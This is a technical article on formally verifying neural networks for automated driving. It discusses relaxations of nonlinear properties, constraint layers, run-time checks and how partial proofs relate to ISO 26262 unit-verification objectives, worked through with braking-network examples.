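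Meeting the requirement at one moment does not guarantee that the car stops in time, because the network's request falls with the closing speed. A car that starts 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead, closing at 14 metres per second, reaches a gap of 11 metres after about 1.8 seconds and is still closing at 7.9 metres per second. From then on the request is too low, and the car hits the vehicle ahead at 3.4 metres per second. If the request met the requirement at every moment, the required deceleration would never rise and the car would stop. An engineer therefore has to prove the property for every situation that the car passes through, as Prebet and colleagues did with their rule for following another car.

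### Bounding a curve with straight lines

Most verifiers are designed for properties that compare a weighted sum of outputs with a constant. The stopping property instead divides the square of one input by another input, the height property multiplies two outputs, and the grip property contains the fourth power of speed.

Bounding the two sides of such a property separately often fails to prove it. Within the sensor tolerances from the robustness example, the gap is 28 to 32 metres and the closing speed is 13.6 to 14.4 metres per second. The request is then at least 3.6 m/s² and the requirement at most 3.7 m/s², so these bounds don't prove that the request always meets the requirement. The property may still hold, because the lowest request occurs at the longest gap and lowest speed, while the highest requirement occurs at the shortest gap and highest speed.

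To keep the two sides together, the engineer multiplies the inequality by g. With y for the request, the property becomes g·y − 2v² ≥ 0, and three straight-line bounds are enough to prove it:

- g·y ≥ 0.28y + 3.6g − 1.008, because (g − 0.28)·(y − 3.6) is never negative.
- v² ≤ 1.4v − 0.4896, because the curve v² lies below the line that joins its ends at 0.68 and 0.72.
- y ≥ 10v − 10g, because the second unit never lowers the request.

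Substituting them gives

g·y − 2v² ≥ 0.8g − 0.0288 ≥ 0.195

The speed cancels out, and substituting the shortest gap gives the final number. Since g is at most 0.32, the request exceeds the requirement by at least 0.6 m/s² throughout the box.

This is a convex relaxation, which replaces the curved set of possible values with a larger set that has no dents, so that a solver can reliably find the maximum. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) developed the method for larger networks at DeepMind in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. The engineer writes the property as a function of inputs and outputs that must not exceed zero, and the solver maximises this function over relaxed versions of the network and of the constraint. A maximum below zero proves the property, but a positive maximum leaves it undecided. For quadratic constraints, Qin and colleagues add a variable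 for every product of two inputs or outputs, bound each product with straight lines like those above, and add a condition that links the products.

### Energy and the cost of confusion

One of their test cases was a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum from its position and angular velocity. Friction removes energy from the pendulum, so the energy after each step must not exceed the energy before it. With height h, angular velocity ω, mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration γ, the energy is

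E = m·γ·h + ½·m·l²·ω²

and the property is E(next state) ≤ E(current state), which is quadratic in both the inputs and the outputs. They generated the training data with a physics simulator and checked the property for all inputs within a small distance of each test state.

A state consists of only three numbers, which made it feasible to compare the relaxation with a search over a grid of 239,000 points. At a distance of 0.02, the search found that the property held for 73.98 per cent of the test states, and the relaxation proved it for 70.00 per cent. At 0.06 the difference grew to 22.05 percentage points, but the relaxation ran about ten times faster.

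Qin and colleagues also compared two networks with similar test accuracy, one of them trained with an extra penalty for energy errors. At 0.06, the relaxation proved the property for 64.16 per cent of the test states with the penalised network and 34.53 per cent with the other. Over 200 predicted steps, the penalised network's pendulum closely followed the simulated one and came to rest, while the other network's kept swinging. The comparison covers one pair of networks. Satisfying the property also does not by itself make a prediction accurate, since a network that always predicts a pendulum hanging still at its lowest point satisfies it for every input.

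Their semantic property allows for the fact that some confusions matter more than others. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist still avoids the person, but one that mistakes the pedestrian for a plastic bag may not. The engineer assigns a cost cⱼ to each wrong label and requires the expected cost to stay below a limit ε. A classifier usually turns its scores yⱼ into probabilities by dividing each e^yⱼ by the sum of all of them. Multiplying the requirement by that sum gives

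Σⱼ e^yⱼ · (cⱼ − ε) ≤ 0

Over a bounded range of scores, each exponential lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives the relaxation. Suppose the penalty is 0 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "plastic bag", the limit is 0.1, and the scores are 4, 2 and 0 respectively. The property holds if the sum of (penalty − limit) × e^score over the three classes is at most 0. Here the sum is about −3.8. If a verifier shows that no score changes by more than 0.5 within the perturbation set, the sum is at most about −0.6 and the property holds throughout the set.

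Qin and colleagues tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with penalties based on how closely a dictionary database relates the class names. For pixel changes of up to 6 brightness steps out of 255, the share of images for which they proved the property was within 0.9 percentage points of the share for which a search found no counterexample. For a property of the sum of two handwritten digits, which involves multiplying probabilities, the relaxation was much looser and the gap reached about 13 points. They acknowledge that the method needs further work to scale to real applications.

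Later verifiers can also split curved functions into cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends splitting from ReLUs to general functions, including those with several inputs. An engineer can then add the constraint to the end of the network as a few extra operations and verify the sign of a single number, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) does for output specifications. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers can solve the problem exactly when the network and the constraints are piecewise linear. With a curved constraint, an engineer may have to settle for bounds or replace the constraint with a stricter piecewise-linear one.

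If the detector outputs the inverse distance q = 1/d instead of the distance d, the height rule becomes 250q ≤ h ≤ 1,200q, which is two linear inequalities.

### Proof, output layer or run-time check

An engineer can prove that the trained network satisfies a constraint, design the output layer so that every output satisfies it, or check each output against it while the car drives.

| Use of the constraint | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
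|---|---|---|
| Proof | The network's own outputs satisfy the constraint for all inputs in the proved set | Inputs outside the set, and any retrained version |
| Output layer | Every output satisfies the constraint, for any input and any weights | Whether the output is accurate and the constraint is true |
| Run-time check | The software detects every violation when it occurs | How often violations occur and what the car does then |

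For the braking request, the output layer could return the larger of the network's value and s²/(2d), up to a maximum of 10 m/s², where s is the closing speed and d is the distance to the obstacle. The car would then request enough braking whenever the tyres can deliver it. But the layer does not check its inputs. If the radar reports a metal bridge as an obstacle 5 metres ahead at a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the layer requests at least 6.4 m/s², even if the network's own output is zero.

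The maximum of 10 m/s² is necessary because the stopping requirement and the tyres' limit can contradict each other. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 16 metres per second, no request satisfies both. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, use a solver to check that a set of constraints permits at least one output for every input. An engineer should do the same before building constraints into a layer.

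Software that predicts the paths of other vehicles often includes equations of vehicle motion. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, describe a network at Uber that outputs an acceleration and a steering angle for each tenth of a second. A layer of fixed equations for a two-axle vehicle then limits the acceleration to 8 m/s² and the steering angle to 45 degrees, and calculates the position, heading and speed. They trained and tested the network on 240 hours of driving data. A network without the equations predicted a turn tighter than the vehicle's minimum radius in 26.0 per cent of its paths, while the network with them never did. Adding the equations hardly changed the average position error after six seconds (4.21 metres instead of 4.25) but reduced the heading error from 7.69 to 4.92 degrees.

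This zero applies only to the turning radius. The equations assume that the wheels do not slip and use the same steering limit at every speed, so a path with a 3-metre radius at 20 metres per second passes, although the sideways acceleration would be 133 m/s². *FeaXDrive* (2026) uses a curvature limit that depends on speed, but only as a penalty during training, which discourages violations but does not rule them out.

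In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to pedestrians and cyclists. In their tests, 88 per cent of an existing network's predicted paths exceeded the physical limits at some point, while none of their own network's did. Their network was less accurate, with an average error of 0.90 metres for the best of six predictions, compared with 0.69 for the original network and 0.82 for a version retrained with a similar loss function. Longer training explains part of the original's lead, but they attribute most of the remaining difference to the physical limits. About 27 per cent of the recorded paths also exceeded the limits, and one vehicle appeared to accelerate at 202 m/s². A network that accurately reproduces such data cannot be proved physically consistent, so an engineer should check the data against the constraint before training.

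For labels, *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides a layer that reads rules from a text file and corrects any output that breaks them. Engineers can use the layer during training or add it to a finished network. On the street videos, training with the layer raised the detection score from 0.288 to 0.303. The paper's example rules require a traffic light to have one of three colours and forbid two at once. During a power cut, a real traffic light has no colour, so the layer would have to add one or remove the light from the output. An attempt to prove the rule for the network alone might have returned such a case as a counterexample, and the engineer could then have corrected the rule.

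The method of correction also affects accuracy. When Giunchiglia and colleagues changed as few labels as possible, all six networks became less accurate. When they more heavily penalized changes to labels that the network usually gets right, none did. The solver took at most about a millisecond per correction. Adding the rules to the training loss without correcting the output hardly reduced the violations. On artificial data, Buleshnyi and colleagues found that exact correction by a solver worked better than approximate correction layers. One of their networks also learned yes-or-no rules from examples alone with almost no violations, so the failures on the street videos may not be inevitable.

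Correcting a contradictory output can hide a sign that the network is unsure. If the scores for red and green are 0.61 and 0.60, a corrected output of "red" looks as certain as any other. Software that records the contradiction before correcting it can also respond by slowing the car. For predicted paths, *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes checks that replace an impossible path with one computed from fixed rules, which often predict less accurately than a trained network.

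### Enlarging a box that is slightly wrong

Geometry can also compensate for an error of known size. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) defines a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box contains the labelled box, because the car may treat anything outside the predicted box as free space. Containment can be written as four linear inequalities, so it is easier to verify than intersection over union (IoU), which measures how much two boxes overlap.

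Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Unaligned but Safe* that if a predicted box has an IoU of at least α with the true box, the software can guarantee that it contains the true box by multiplying its width and height by (2 − α)/α about its centre. For example, a worst case for α = 0.5 is a predicted box that covers only the left half of a person 40 pixels wide. Its centre is 10 pixels from the person's left edge and 30 from the right, so its half-width has to grow from 10 to 30 pixels, a factor of 3.

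On images from a driving simulator, a common detector needed an enlargement factor of at most 2.26 for cars at this threshold, and 1.08 on average. A planner that already keeps a distance from each box can use a smaller factor. With a buffer of 50 centimetres on each side and a largest possible car width of 7.43 metres (the diagonal of the longest and widest car under German traffic law), the factor falls from 3 to 2.87.

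The guarantee assumes that the IoU never falls below α. A robustness proof can establish this bound for images close to recorded ones, but the theorem does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses entirely. The robustness proof may also justify a smaller enlargement. In the earlier example, each edge of the predicted box was within 4 pixels of the true edge, so adding 4 pixels on every side is enough.

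### Consistent and wrong

A detector's outputs can be consistent with geometry and still describe the scene wrongly. In a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall at 10 metres and an adult 1.7 metres tall at 15.5 metres both appear about 55 pixels tall. If the detector reports the child as an adult at 15.5 metres, its output still satisfies the height rule. At 14 metres per second, the car must brake at 9.8 m/s² to stop within the actual 10 metres, but at only 6.3 m/s² to stop within the reported 15.5 metres.

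The traffic-light rule has the same weakness, since a network that outputs "green" for every red light never breaks it. Proving the constraint, enforcing it in an output layer or checking it at run time does not rule out these errors, because the constraint permits them. Comparing the detector's distance with a lidar measurement would expose the error about the child, unless the lidar measurement is wrong in the same way.

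## Whether partial proofs meet the intent at ASIL C and D

Under the 2018 definition, proving one formally written property counts as formal verification. At ASIL C or D, a developer must also show that the proof serves the purpose of software unit verification, which ISO states as a set of objectives for the whole unit.

### The objectives of unit verification

Clause 9.1 of Part 6 lists four objectives. Developers have to provide evidence that:

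- the design of the unit satisfies the software requirements allocated to it and is suitable for implementation;
- the unit properly implements the safety measures that came out of the safety analyses;
- the finished unit complies with its design and fulfils the allocated requirements with the required ASIL;
- the unit contains "neither undesired functionalities nor undesired properties" that affect functional safety.

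In clause 9.4.2, ISO makes these objectives mandatory, adds the hardware interface and sufficient computing resources to them, and requires developers to apply an "appropriate combination" of the methods in Table 7.

An allocated requirement is derived step by step from a safety goal and assigned to the unit. A proof helps show that the unit fulfils its allocated requirements only if the proved property is one of them or supports one. The objective about undesired behaviour is open-ended because nobody can list in advance everything a unit should not do.

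In model-based development, ISO accepts the implementation model and its supporting documents as the specification of the unit. A supplier might therefore use the trained network as the specification of its code. The code would then comply if it computed the same outputs as the network, even if the network missed pedestrians, so compliance wouldn't show that the network satisfies its allocated requirements. Developers can check that the outputs match with a back-to-back comparison test, which ISO highly recommends at ASIL C and D. Salay and Czarnecki consider that method inapplicable to machine learning, but it seems to suit the step from trained weights to vehicle software.

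### How to read the method tables

Clause 4.3 explains how to read the tables. Developers apply all the recommended entries when they are numbered 1, 2 and 3. Entries numbered 1a, 1b and 1c are alternatives, from which developers choose a combination. All fourteen methods in Table 7 are alternatives. Developers should prefer the methods with the higher recommendation, but may use methods that are not in the table. They have to justify why their combination, or even a single method, meets the requirement.

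At ASIL D, ISO highly recommends ten of the fourteen methods and recommends three others, including formal verification. Several of the ten lose most of their value on a trained network. A reviewer can inspect the one-line formula of the braking network, but not millions of weights. Control flow analysis looks for faults such as unreachable code, but a network's code is usually the same sequence of multiplications, additions and maxima whatever its weights are. A developer who omits these methods needs another that examines the weights, and few besides proof do. Proofs can therefore matter more in the rationale than their "+" (recommended) rating implies.

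The same holds for test coverage. Clause 9.4.4 requires developers to measure how much of the code the tests execute, and at ASIL D the preferred measures cover branches and the conditions that decide them. If each unit of the braking network is written as one if-statement, two tests achieve full coverage. At a gap of 28 metres and a closing speed of 14 metres per second, only the first unit is active and the request is 4.2 m/s², where 3.5 is needed. At 60 metres and 10 metres per second, only the second is active and the request is 0.5 m/s², below the limit of 1.0. Both results look acceptable, but the request is still 2.5 m/s² at 100 metres and 10 metres per second.

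When coverage is insufficient, ISO accepts further tests or a rationale based on other methods. For conventional code at ASIL D, NVIDIA's process accepts only formal verification as an explanation for untested code. A proof over a region of inputs could serve the same purpose for a network, and would also reveal the fault that the two tests missed.

### The case for counting properties

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 gives properties more weight than the 2011 edition did. The 2011 edition, as quoted by Salay and Czarnecki, required software safety requirements to address each software-based function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. In the corresponding 2018 clause, ISO asks developers to consider the "safety-related functionalities and properties" of the software. For unit testing, the 2011 edition called for confidence in the absence of unintended functionality,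 and the 2018 edition extends this to unintended properties.

These changes matter because the note that counts properties among the requirements is weak support by itself. Clause 4.2 treats notes and examples as guidance that developers must not read as requirements, whereas clause 6.4.1 mentions properties within a requirement.

Nothing in clause 9.4.2 implies that a proof has to cover the whole unit. If NVIDIA's process can verify a conventional unit by proving some requirements and testing others, the same should be possible for a network.

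The comparison does not hold for undesired behaviour. NVIDIA argues that a fully proved unit is unlikely to contain unintended functionality, mainly because the tool identifies exactly which variables the unit reads and writes, and the contracts fully express the requirements on changes to data. The braking network meets the condition on variables, since it reads two numbers and writes one, but not the condition on contracts, because a partial specification leaves many outputs unconstrained. Testing cannot fill this gap as it does for NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's informal requirements are written down, whereas nobody can write the full requirement for a pedestrian detector.

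### A network that never brakes

Suppose every weight in the braking network is zero, so that it always requests 0 m/s². The table compares the five kinds of property with the objectives and shows whether this useless network has each property.

| Property | Contribution to "fulfils its requirements" | Contribution to "no undesired behaviour" | Does the zero network pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Supports a requirement that limits the effect of sensor error | Excludes jumps near the checked inputs | Yes |
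| Output bounds | Direct, if the limit comes from a safety goal | Excludes outputs beyond the limit in the stated region | Upper bounds yes, positive lower bounds no |
| Monotonicity | Fixes the direction of the response but not its size | Excludes reversed responses | Yes |
| Invariance to physical transformations | Extends a correct decision to altered inputs | Excludes changes caused by the modelled effect | Yes |
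| Consistency with physics | Direct for the stopping requirement | Excludes impossible outputs | Grip limit yes, stopping requirement no |

An engineer could prove robustness, upper bounds, monotonicity and invariance for a network that always requests zero braking and so lets the car drive into every obstacle. Requiring the braking request to fall strictly as the gap to the obstacle grows would exclude this network, but it would also exclude good networks, which should request no braking at any large gap.

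For a classifier, the result depends on how robustness is defined. A detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" passes if its output near a photograph only has to match its own output on that photograph. It fails classification robustness around every photograph labelled "pedestrian", because that property requires the output to match the label. The labels therefore specify part of the intended function, but only near the photographs.

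A single test exposes the zero network, and ISO highly recommends requirements-based tests at every ASIL. This argument supports the combination of methods called for in clause 9.4.2, but not proofs alone. Proofs can also strengthen the tests. If a network is monotone in the gap and the closing speed, one test result sets a lower limit on its output for every shorter gap and higher speed.

The original braking network is monotone over the sensor tolerance from the robustness example, which covers gaps of 28 to 32 metres and closing speeds of 13.6 to 14.4 metres per second. A check can therefore divide this range into four boxes, run the network once for each at the box's longest gap and lowest speed, and compare the request with the largest deceleration needed anywhere in the box. Only the last test point, at 32 metres and 14.0 metres per second, also activates the second unit, which adds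 0.1 m/s² to the 3.8 m/s² from the first.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Request at the test point (m/s²) | Largest need in the box (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 30 | 13.6 to 14.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 28 to 30 | 14.0 to 14.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 30 to 32 | 13.6 to 14.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 30 to 32 | 14.0 to 14.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Four tests and one proof of monotonicity together establish the stopping requirement for the whole range, though neither the tests nor the proof would be enough alone. The zero network fails all four tests. Like monotonicity, the method suits inputs that are measured quantities but rarely suits pixels.

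### Properties that trace to no hazard

Many published proofs concern properties that do not come from any allocated safety requirement. If a verifier shows that a sign classifier tolerates a change of 0.004 in every pixel, engineers still have to trace that figure to a hazard, and often it was chosen because the verifier could prove it. Such a proof adds little to the evidence that the unit fulfils its requirements.

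In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, Khlaaf and Ryan object to proofs of robustness around single data points. They argue that meaningful regions around a point are difficult to define, that the regions in use are arbitrary, and that nobody can enumerate all the points around which a classifier should be constant. They find it unclear what claim in a safety argument such a proof could support. They see more promise in verifying systems that have a mathematical specification, and consider the specifications of perception systems unsuited to proof.

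The objection that the regions are arbitrary is weaker for the braking network, because its region is the tolerance of its sensors. It is also weaker for haze and camera tilt, because an engineer can base the range of haze on visibility and the range of tilt on the camera's mounting tolerance. The objection about unforeseen inputs still applies to any property that engineers prove point by point.

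Practitioners reached a similar view of the whole standard. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held monthly workshops on perception networks with experts from the Swedish automotive industry, including Volvo's truck and car makers. They report that the workshops confirmed a basic conflict between ISO 26262 and the nature of deep networks. They mostly recommend measures outside the network, including testing the whole system in simulation and building a safety cage, a surrounding program that restricts what the network can make the car do. They also recommend learning from aerospace. They assessed the first edition of the standard. They acknowledge that the workshop material is relevant to industry but hard to trace or replicate. The material is evidence of what experienced engineers found difficult, but it does not measure how well any method works.

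### Formal verification or static analysis

Some of these proofs could also fall under another entry in Table 7, static analysis based on abstract interpretation, which ISO recommends at all four ASILs. It recommends formal verification only at C and D. Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, and interval arithmetic is its simplest form. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on the use of formal methods, treats abstract interpretation as a formal method, alongside solvers and model checking. The same interval calculation could therefore be listed under either entry.

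Moving a proof from one heading to the other gains nothing at ASIL C and D, because both methods are rated a single "+" there. It helps at ASIL A and B, where ISO makes no recommendation for or against formal verification. Listing one calculation under both headings would add no confidence at any level.

The footnote to the static analysis entry suggests a sensible way to divide these proofs between static analysis and formal verification. ISO describes analyses that check code or a model against defined rules, for example to find data-type problems and uninitialised variables. Such rules apply to any program and need no functional specification. A limit on needless braking comes from a hazard, and a developer has to write it as a requirement, so its proof fits better under formal verification.

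For a network, the general rules mostly concern numbers that leave their permitted range. Suppose the vehicle software stores the braking request as a signed eight-bit number in steps of 0.1 m/s², so the largest value is 12.7 m/s². The interval bound on the original network's request is 15 m/s², which does not rule out an overflow that could turn hard braking into a negative request. The linear bound of 12.5 m/s² does rule it out. This proof does not require a definition of correct braking, and it also works for image networks if the bounds are tight enough.

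Khlaaf and Ryan recommend static analysis for the software around a network as well. They ran Polyspace on the source code of the object detector YOLO and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code and many unchecked calls that release memory. They warn that these calls could lead to incorrect but plausible weights being loaded. A proof about the intended weights would then not apply to the network the car runs. They also found that two processes in a demonstration program could access the same image buffer at once. If a product used that code, the detector could receive a corrupted image even if every property had been proved.

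### The strongest partial specification, plus requirements on data

Salay and Czarnecki accept that no proof can replace the missing specification, and divide the task between two documents. One contains the strongest partial specification that developers can find for each safety requirement, and the other contains requirements on the training, validation and test data. The two documents together have to address the possible violations. Developers have to check that they also cover the input domain adequately, which is meant to compensate for the incomplete specification.

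To be representative, the data have to cover the range of possible inputs and contain more examples where an error would be more dangerous. Salay and Czarnecki borrow the method from ordinary software testing, where engineers divide the inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour and sample from each combination of classes. Developers then check the collected data against the requirements and quantify the remaining uncertainty, such as sensor noise or differences between the test images and the road.

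The developers of a pedestrian detector might distinguish four light conditions, three kinds of weather, five distances and three degrees of concealment, which gives 180 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians in one combination, they need 299 independent images without a miss, or 53,820 images for all combinations. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the total is about 539,000. Successive frames of one video are far from independent, so the developers would have to record many more frames than this.

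Salay and Czarnecki read the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 as treating every failure on the test set as serious at every ASIL, which is close to requiring tests without a single miss. Engineers accept a small failure rate in hardware because they cannot eliminate random faults, but they can correct any software error on a known input. Some errors on the test set are normal for neural networks, so Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers reduce the error rate to an acceptable level, which depends on the ASIL, and handle the remaining errors in the system's architecture.

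Proofs and data support each other in this scheme. A partial specification can be used to generate new test images, for example by adding snow to existing ones, and to find data that contradict it. But nobody can demonstrate that a partial specification is the strongest available, and the proposal sets no threshold for "adequate" coverage. An assessor at ASIL D would have to accept the developer's reasons for judging the specification to be the strongest available and the coverage to be adequate.

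### What newer standards add

ISO/IEC's 2023 standard, which covers neural networks in general rather than cars specifically, lists four kinds of property. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same over a domain. Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies, which an engineer can state as a threshold. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most, for instance whether a classifier recognises a car by its wheels. Reachability concerns whether a system that the network controls can enter a set of forbidden states over many steps. The standard does not list monotonicity, but it states that its list is not exhaustive.

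Two statements in the ISO/IEC standard bear on unit verification. The first is that local guarantees apply only to the given sample, not to other samples in the data set. The second is that using a stability criterion requires prior information about the expected output, which may come from the developer, a simulation or a solver. Some of this information is missing for a perception network. ISO/IEC presents formal methods as a complement to statistical evaluation and allows inconclusive verdicts. The standard gives developers an agreed vocabulary and a procedure, but no reason to treat a proof as sufficient.

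The main addition in the automotive field is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less mature than a full international standard. ISO says the document covers safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk exists. It focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. UL Solutions, which sells training on the document, lists assurance arguments among its topics. A proved property could serve as evidence in such an argument.

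According to CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), the document does not define how AI systems achieve compliance with an ASIL. CARIAD is Volkswagen's software company, and its article promotes its own method for closing this gap, so a developer should check the claim against the document's clauses before relying on it. If the claim is right, neither standard specifies which methods are enough for a network at ASIL C or D.

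CARIAD's proposal adds three phases to development: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has required properties, such as robustness, and test methods that check them. Following an idea in IEC 61508, CARIAD rates the rigour of each method, so that more effective methods justify a higher ASIL. A developer at Volkswagen reports that the procedure helped his team find gaps in its data selection. The article does not mention formal proofs, but rating a proof by its effectiveness would require determining how much it reduces the risk, which Table 7 leaves to the developer's rationale.

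### From a hazard to a proof and its gap

Suppose the developers have retrained the network, and its braking request is now 20 × max(0, v − g), capped at 10 m/s². For a closing speed of s metres per second and a gap of d metres, the request is s − 0.2d whenever that is positive, up to the cap.

Needless braking can cause a collision with the car behind. Suppose the safety goal for this hazard has ASIL C. The property derived earlier limits the braking request to 1.0 m/s² when the gap d is at least 60 m and the closing speed s is at most 10 m/s. Under these conditions s − 0.2d is at most 10 − 12 = −2, so the request is zero and the property holds with a wide margin.

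The proof covers the gap that the radar measures, but the hazard depends on the real gap. When the radar reports the metal bridge as an obstacle 5 metres ahead, closing at 8 metres per second, the network requests braking at 7.0 m/s² on an empty road. The property doesn't apply, because the measured gap doesn't meet its condition.

Needless braking is also possible outside the proved region. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 14 metres per second, the network requests 8.0 m/s², although steady braking at 3.3 m/s² would be enough. If the developers limited requests to 1.5 m/s² above the braking needed, the network would fail that requirement. Together with a lower limit, this would confine the request to a band. Narrowing the band would bring the partial specification closer to a functional one and weaken the reason for training a network.

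When the network fails to request braking, the hazard is a collision with the vehicle ahead, and its safety goal might have ASIL D. Without braking, the time gap, d divided by s, shrinks by one second every second. Braking at a deceleration of at least s²/d stops it from shrinking. If the network requests at least that deceleration whenever the time gap is exactly 1.4 seconds, a time gap that starts above 1.4 seconds can never fall below it, so the car never reaches the vehicle ahead.

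At a time gap of 1.4 seconds, d is 1.4s, so the necessary request is s / 1.4, or about 0.714s. The network requests s − 0.28s = 0.72s, which is just enough. For closing speeds up to 12 metres per second, the request stays below the cap, so the property holds. The property is linear, so an ordinary verifier can prove it, and the zero network fails it. The result covers the whole approach, so it is a reachability guarantee in the sense of ISO/IEC.

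The guarantee ends below 1.4 seconds. At a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the network requests braking of 9.6 m/s², more than the 6.0 m/s² needed for steady braking to prevent a collision. But the request then falls as the car slows, and the car hits the vehicle ahead at about 1.8 metres per second.

The table lists what the two arguments leave open and the evidence that could fill each gap.

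| Gap | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The reported obstacle does not exist | Rate of false obstacles in recorded driving, and a comparison with a second sensor |
| Braking is too hard outside the proved region | Further upper limits, and tests between them |
| The vehicle ahead brakes, or the car's own brakes respond late | A proof that includes the other vehicle's braking, and measured brake delays |
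| The detector misses a pedestrian, so no gap reaches the network | Tests on data with stated coverage, and an obstacle detector that does not depend on the camera |
| The vehicle software differs from the proved formula | Proofs or comparison tests on the final software version |

Only the missed pedestrian puts the ASIL D argument in serious doubt. Engineers can narrow the other gaps with measurements and further proofs about a few numbers. Robustness and invariance proofs extend the detector's correct detections to similar images, but they cannot show that the detector detects people in scenes unlike any in the data.

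ISO 26262 lets developers decompose a requirement between independent elements, for example an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, so they don't have to rely on the detector alone. One requirement could be assigned to a trained pedestrian detector and the other to a programmed obstacle detector that uses lidar or radar. Salay and Czarnecki go further and propose a pattern in which only the programmed component carries the safety requirement, and the network optimises behaviour within the limits that component sets. In the decomposed design, unit verification of the pedestrian detector follows the ASIL B column, which makes no recommendation for or against formal verification. Developers have to show that the two elements are independent, which is difficult if heavy rain can blind both the camera and the lidar.
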